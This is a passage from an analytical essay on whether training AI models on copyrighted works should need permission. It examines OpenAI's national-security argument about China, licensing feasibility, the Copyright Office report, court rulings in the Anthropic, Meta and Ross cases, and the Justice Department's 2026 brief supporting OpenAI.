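Lee cites a September 2024 ruling by a court in Hangzhou, China, which was upheld that December. The judges indicated that developers may train on other people's works if there is no evidence that they aim to use the works' original expression or unreasonably harm the owners' interests. Sag (2025), in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, adds that if the Communist Party found copyright in the way of its AI ambitions, Chinese law would change "almost instantaneously". So OpenAI was probably right that its Chinese competitors would have the data. But it was less fair to imply that they would get it only by ignoring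 the law, since the Hangzhou judges set conditions that resemble those of fair use.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because Congress could instead let developers train without permission but make them pay, which is the statutory licence that AI Progress rejected. The government could also buy licences or, as OpenAI proposed, release more of its own data. Critics mostly attacked the principle. Stephens (2025), in *Should We Throw Copyright Under the Bus to Compete with China*, compared the idea to legalising patent theft at home because patent infringement is rife in China. CreativeFuture (2025) wrote to the same White House office that October, objecting to "unamerican rules" that would abrogate private property and weaken freedom of contract. Both assume that training takes something the owner has a right to withhold, which is not the case if training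 is fair use.

Wynn-Williams, who wrote *Careless People*, testified to a Senate committee that Meta had used the prospect of a Chinese victory to oppose meaningful regulation of any kind. The Illusion of More's *Copyright and AI in a World of Whiplash Public Policy* concludes that her testimony should cast doubt on OpenAI's use of the same argument. Her testimony is a reason for suspicion, but the argument may sometimes be correct even if companies overuse it.

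### Whether licences could supply the data

Copyright owners mainly disputed the claim that having to ask permission would deprive American companies of data. In its filing of 14 March, the Copyright Alliance argued that a licensing market already existed and listed the Associated Press, Condé Nast, News Corp and Universal Music among those with licences, partnerships or similar arrangements for AI. It reasoned that developers pay for chips and cloud computing and should treat creative work as another business cost. It also argued that a new exception would stunt the market, since developers who expect to get works free have little reason to pay for them. The alliance therefore asked for a "no touch" approach to copyright, except for requiring developers to keep and publish records of the unlicensed works they use.

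Like OpenAI, the alliance opposed opt-outs, but it objected that owners could not use them effectively, whereas OpenAI feared that owners would use them. A song may be on a streaming service, in the background of someone else's video and on a pirate site, and its owner cannot attach an objection to every copy. Owners usually opt out through robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated programs should not visit, but it applies to a website or address rather than to a work. Using it may also remove the site from search results. Owners can also do little about models that developers have already trained, because removing whole works from them is difficult.

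Other filings emphasized jobs and rights. In a letter quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, members of the entertainment industry said that removing copyright protections would put at risk 2.3 million jobs and over $229 billion in annual wages. They wrote that AI companies could get the material by "negotiating appropriate licenses with copyright holders — just as every other industry does". By the Copyright Alliance's wider measure, the core copyright industries employed 11.6 million people in 2023 and contributed over $2 trillion to GDP. These totals show that the industries are important, but not how many of the jobs depend on AI developers needing permission to use copyrighted work.

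The Artist Rights Institute (2025), whose filing appeared on the musicians' blog The Trichordist, began from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration gives everyone a right to protection of the "moral and material interests" in their scientific, literary or artistic work. Of all the filers, the Institute came closest to demanding consent itself, because a moral interest might include refusing an offer of money. A songwriter can make this argument more naturally than a record company can.

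Sag, who teaches the law of AI at Emory University, gave the best answer on licensing. He noted that Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. If the *New York Times* prints fifty pages a day with 4,000 words on each, and a word makes 1.3 tokens, it produces about 1.82 million tokens a week and would need about 158,500 years to reach 15 trillion. Sag concluded that licensing at that scale "is a fantasy". He still saw a place for licences where developers want high-quality material behind paywalls, or where AI search tools produce text very close to the original.

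His calculation shows that no single publisher could supply enough text for a leading model, but few people had suggested that one could. By the same arithmetic, about 1,600 newspapers of that size, each with a century of back issues, would have enough. The harder problem is that the open web belongs to an enormous number of people, most of whom have never licensed anything and would be expensive to find. The deals on the alliance's list are largely with publishers, image libraries and other organisations that control many works. Google's *A practical approach to creative content and AI training* similarly mentions agreements with "several publishers". Licensing can therefore replace some unlicensed copying, but nobody in this exchange showed that it could replace nearly all.

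Sag also warned that a ban would drive training abroad. Developers could train models in Singapore, Israel or Japan, then serve American customers from there or bring the finished models back to the United States. He thinks this would be lawful because a trained model is generally not itself a copy of the works. This is a reason against a strict American rule, under which the country might lose an industry without protecting many authors. It also weakens OpenAI's prediction, because if American companies can train abroad and use the results at home, a defeat over fair use would not leave China as the only place with good models.

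### What the law should do for technology

Besides cost, Sag relies on American courts' long acceptance of what he calls nonexpressive copying, in which a machine copies a work but does not pass its expression on to readers. Plagiarism detectors and searchable digital libraries work this way, and he thinks training usually does too. He and a colleague found that the European Union, Japan, Israel and Singapore also allow some training without express authorisation. He asked that the Action Plan affirm the importance of fair use for training, and that Congress legislate if the courts ruled that training was not fair use. He saw no way for an agency or the president to change the law alone. The Authors Alliance (2025) went further, saying that legislation recognising training as fair use would do much to prevent protracted litigation.

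The Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts", and Lee argued in his testimony that technological progress matters to the country as much as artistic progress. The Supreme Court has weighed both in cases about video recorders, file sharing and smartphone software. In the smartphone case, *Google v. Oracle*, it told courts to consider the public benefits of the copying. AI Progress and the Copyright Alliance quote the same clause of the Constitution for opposite purposes. They can do so because progress is the clause's goal and authors' exclusive rights are the means.

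Lee also argued that stricter rules would favor large companies. One federal judge had suggested that using pirated copies could never be fair use. If so, Lee said, developers might have to buy and scan books, as Anthropic eventually did at a cost of many millions of dollars. Google already had its database of scanned books, but small companies and independent researchers would have little chance. His argument concerned the price of lawful copies. A duty to license the works as well would presumably add to the cost.

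Lee was a more cautious witness than the companies might have wanted. He thought that even the training might not be fair use if a model routinely reproduces its training material. He advised Congress to pass nothing for now and let the courts decide the cases. The same caution would count against the declaration AI Progress wanted from policymakers. He also quotes a 1973 Supreme Court opinion saying that Congress may withhold copyright protection when it thinks the national interest requires free distribution. On that view, the country may put technology ahead of authors, but elected legislators should make that choice.

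### Where Turkewitz would probably disagree

Turkewitz does not appear to have published a response to either submission, so his position on them has to be inferred. He would surely reject the conclusion that training should be lawful without permission, and probably also the idea that asking for permission amounts to denying access. Google's complaint about lengthy negotiations is close to Meta's complaint about "frictions", which he dismissed. It is less clear from his writing on consent how he would treat the claims that AI leadership is a security interest and that models need a lot of data, since he could accept both and still want developers to ask for permission.

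Turkewitz dismissed EFF's warning about China and Iran in the Equustek dispute, and he might likewise say that Chinese developers' conduct should not decide American copyright law. But EFF feared setting a bad example, while OpenAI feared losing a competition, which setting a good example does not help to win.

Turkewitz might also accuse OpenAI of choosing among rules to suit itself, as he accused the Internet Association of doing. In its submission, OpenAI says the Chinese government regards violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw", and it asks for export rules to protect model weights, the internal values that training produces, from theft. In the same submission, it asks to keep using other people's intellectual property without their permission. OpenAI would answer that stealing a model is plainly unlawful while training is fair use, and if the courts agree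 about training, the two positions are consistent.

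## What the government and the courts did next

### The Copyright Office's report on AI training

The Copyright Office gave the first detailed official view after the companies' submissions, and it was not the one they wanted. In May 2025 the office issued a pre-publication report on training generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. It concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes. Much depended on how people used the finished model. If they used it mainly to make works similar to those in its training data, the office thought the training might not be "transformative", a term courts use for copying that serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

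The office also took a broad view of market harm. Courts usually ask whether a use gives buyers a substitute for the copied work. Under the office's theory, which lawyers call market dilution, courts would also count sales that authors lose to a model's output even if none of it copies their work. A romance novelist could claim harm from large numbers of machine-written romances that did not resemble her books. The office admitted that this was "uncharted territory".

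EFF attacked the theory in a post that Techdirt republished as *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training*. It objected that the office had confused training a model with using it, that no court had accepted the theory, and that competition from original works is not a harm copyright law recognises. It also saw no evidence that fans of Julia Quinn, who wrote the Bridgerton novels, would switch to any romance a machine could produce. EFF is probably right about Quinn, but its argument is less convincing for background music or stock photographs, whose buyers often don't know who made them.

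The office came closest to Turkewitz's position when it suggested that courts consider whether developers had respected owners' right "to control" their works. EFF replied that owners have no right to control fair uses. This is correct, but a court can rely on it only after deciding that the use is fair, and the office was discussing how courts should make that decision.

Courts do not have to follow the report. President Trump fired the office's director, Shira Perlmutter, shortly after the report's release, and her lawsuit over the dismissal was still going on in September 2026, as Fischer and Flynn reported in *Scoop* (2026).

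### The Action Plan and Trump's remarks

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The 23-page plan urged federal agencies to repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, but did not endorse the companies' view of fair use. Publishers Weekly counted one mention of intellectual property, in a list of things to protect from security risks.

Trump went much further when he spoke at a summit that afternoon. He said that it was "not doable" to run a successful AI programme while paying for every book or article, and that China was not paying. He compared a model to a person who learns by reading, and said that AI must be free to use that knowledge without "the complexity of contract negotiations". He made an exception for copying or plagiarising an article. His remarks combined OpenAI's arguments about learning and China with Google's objection to negotiating. But copyright law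 is about copying, and a developer, unlike a reader, has to copy a book to train a model on it.

Officials later told Politico that the administration wanted the courts to decide. Before Trump spoke, the Association of American Publishers had welcomed a plan that did not weaken copyright in the way some technology companies had advocated. Two days before the launch, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill much closer to what Turkewitz wants. It would let people sue companies that trained AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without explicit consent.

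By March 2026 the administration had moved towards Trump's view. Its recommendations to Congress stated that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws", according to a Justice Department filing that quotes them (The Intercept, *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit*, 2026). AI Progress, the companies' coalition, had asked policymakers to affirm much the same thing a year earlier. The administration also suggested that Congress consider helping owners license their works collectively, but without legislating on when developers need a licence.

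### The Anthropic and Meta rulings

In June 2025, before the plan came out, two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other on whether developers could train models on books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered the training separately from how Anthropic had built its library. He called the training "transformative—spectacularly so" and thought it would be "unthinkable" to charge people each time they drew on a book they had read. He found no relevant market harm because the training had not given the public copies or infringing imitations of the authors' books. But he held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to keep pirated books in a central library. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) welcomed this distinction. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where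 Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

The settlement is large, but the ruling behind it gives little support to the demand that developers get authors' consent before training on their work. Anthropic faced liability for taking pirated books. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys a copy of a novel may train on it even if the novelist objects.

Judge Vince Chhabria agreed in *Kadrey v. Meta* that training was highly transformative, and he treated Meta's downloads from pirate sites as part of the same use. But he disagreed with Alsup about the effect on the market. He wrote that models could flood the market with competing books, so developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" even for training. Meta still won because the plaintiffs had barely argued this point. Chhabria acknowledged that this kind of harm, known as market dilution, had never made a difference in a case before.

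Neither ruling settled the matter for other developers, because a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges and each case depended on its own evidence. The writers suing Anthropic had not complained about what its models produced, and those suing Meta had offered little proof of lost sales. A newspaper that could show that a chatbot reproduced its articles or drew away its readers would have a different case from either.

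### The Justice Department's brief for OpenAI

On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department sided with OpenAI in the copyright case brought by the New York Times. It filed a statement of interest, which is much like a friend-of-the-court brief but does not need the court's permission. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) called the filing a "huge victory" for OpenAI, though the judge, Sidney Stein, is free to ignore it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks it was the government's first direct intervention in the lawsuits over AI training.

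The department gave national security and competitiveness as reasons for intervening. It cited the use of AI in intelligence analysis, drones and missile targeting, and argued that rules that hold back American AI help "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered." It also repeated EFF's argument that licensing would favour the largest companies, and added that much of the money would go to "old mainstream media companies."

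These reasons resemble OpenAI's, but the department claimed less. OpenAI had told the White House that without fair use the race with China was effectively over. The department did not name China, and in a footnote it took no position on whether licensing would be feasible. It argued only that a duty to pay would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage. Fischer and Flynn report that Vivek Shah, who runs the publisher Ziff Davis, called the government's argument muddled. The department's positions are compatible, because licences might be available but expensive. But if licensing is feasible, the security argument is about cost, which has to be weighed against what authors lose.

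Most of the department's legal argument did not depend on national security. The department divided a model's development into collecting works, training on them and producing output, and defended only the training. It argued that training has a different kind of purpose from an article, because the model learns statistical patterns from the article, while the article exists to inform or entertain a reader. It compared this to *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court let Google copy code exactly to build a new smartphone platform. The department accepted that output which reconstructs an article might not be fair use, but said that courts should judge output separately. It returned to security only near the end, listing it among the public benefits of training because officials can use models to analyse facts that newspapers report.

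On market harm, the department argued that training cannot replace a newspaper because it shows nothing to the public. It called Perlmutter's reasoning "threadbare" and Chhabria's "deeply flawed". Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and the department claimed that on Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published. The example works against charging for influence, but it does not address Chhabria's concern about volume, since one writer cannot flood a market.

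Another law firm, Sterne Kessler, points out that the department's analysis does not depend on how a developer got the works. That leaves open whether training on pirated copies is fair use, a serious omission after the Anthropic settlement.

In 2025 OpenAI asked the government to weigh in on copyright lawsuits, and the government later filed a brief in OpenAI's own case. This sequence fits the charge that company lobbying becomes public policy, but it does not show that the lobbying caused the brief. Trump had stated his view more than a year earlier, and the department could have found its legal arguments in several places. It quoted Alsup at length and cited an article by Edward Lee against market dilution, and Sag recognised his own theory of nonexpressive copying in the brief's reasoning.

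The department's filing may also have other explanations. According to Fischer and Flynn's sources, it surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, so it probably did not reflect a policy agreed across government. Fischer and Flynn describe it as part of a pattern of interventions by the administration in media cases. The department's remarks about old media, and its citation of an independent writer's criticism of the Times over data centres, suggest that hostility to the newspaper may have played a part. Techdirt's *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) agreed with the department's argument but denied that the department had any credibility.

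### The Ross appeal and the replies

Four weeks later, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, the AI start-up that EFF had used as an example of how licensing can harm competition. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the ruling the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use.

Ross's program answered legal questions with passages from court decisions, which nobody owns. To teach it which passages suited which questions, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, basing the questions on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were original enough for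 copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw.

The facts also weaken EFF's example. The headnotes were "an easy way" to frame questions, and the contractor could presumably have written its own from the decisions. The headnotes had one owner, and Ross knew who it was. But Westlaw refused Ross a licence, which shows that requiring consent can let a dominant company keep a rival from using its material.

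Ross had drawn the court's attention to the Justice Department's statement, but Thomson Reuters replied that it didn't support Ross's defence (Law360, *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*). The court stressed that Ross's program was not generative, since it only returned existing text. Lawyers still expect parties to test the reasoning in other AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance thinks the reasoning should worry generative AI companies (Madigan 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

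On 29 October, the Copyright Alliance filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the OpenAI case, taking the opposite side from the Justice Department. In its press release, the group asked the court to stop generative AI's "stealing" of creative works (Copyright Alliance, 2026). Calling the training stealing assumes it is unlawful, which is what Stein has to decide.

EFF had argued for fair use again on 31 August, the day before the department filed. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *EFF to Courts*, compared the fear of AI to earlier alarms about player pianos, cameras and video recorders. In a passage quoted by Walled Culture, they warned that market dilution would give publishers "unchecked veto power" over any expression that might compete with theirs. This overstates the danger, because market dilution bears on whether copying is fair. A publisher could use the theory against a company that had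 copied its books to build a model, but not against a rival novelist who had copied nothing.

Stein does not appear to have ruled by early December. On 3 November *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, still described the OpenAI cases as the most important opportunity to resolve the question. Two days later Williams reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) that American courts had not settled it. Turkewitz does not appear to have published any comment on the Copyright Office's report, the Action Plan, the rulings or the department's brief.

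### Licensing deals and competition with China

In its 2025 request, OpenAI assumed that having to get permission would cut American developers off from data. The most prominent licensing deal since then provides little evidence about whether it would. In December 2025, Disney agreed to let more than 200 of its characters appear in Sora videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance's *Bringing Law and Order to the AI Wild West* treated the deal as a sign that copyright owners and AI companies can both thrive when they work together.

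But the deal was about output. Sag told Fortune (2025) that AI companies had to filter out Darth Vader or get permission to show him. In *The Mouse and the Model* (2025), he argued that useful models inevitably memorise some of their training data, and that OpenAI and Disney had in effect put a price on that risk. He saw this as a retreat from "fair use absolutism". The deal collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI decided to close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that no money had changed hands. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) adds that the agreement used stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, and included no cash licence fee.

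Universal Music's settlement with Udio, which makes a music generator, is better evidence that copyright owners will license their works for AI training. The two companies agreed on licences to train on Universal's recordings and songs. But Universal, like the owners in most of the earlier deals, controls many works.

Sag argued in November 2025 that collective licensing could not work for the web's many small copyright owners either. A music society such as ASCAP can pay songwriters according to what gets played. Nobody can reliably trace which texts shaped a chatbot's answer, so a similar body for AI would have to divide its money equally among everyone whose writing was in the training data, including people who had only posted on social media. Most shares would cost more to pay out than they were worth. Sag also noted that some existing deals are mainly about access. Reddit, for example,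 does not own the copyright in its users' posts, so it could not sue developers for copying them.

His argument is strongest for casual posts. It is weaker for books, because a developer can keep a list of the books it copies and could pay for each one without tracing its influence. Such payments would help many authors, but they would leave most of the web unlicensed and would not help authors who want to refuse permission.

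OpenAI's prediction that the United States would lose the AI race to China if developers needed permission to train on copyrighted works cannot yet be tested, because American companies have kept training on unlicensed works. Chinese developers also differ from American ones in their chips and funding, so the size of the gap between the two countries' models does not show how much copyright law contributes to it.
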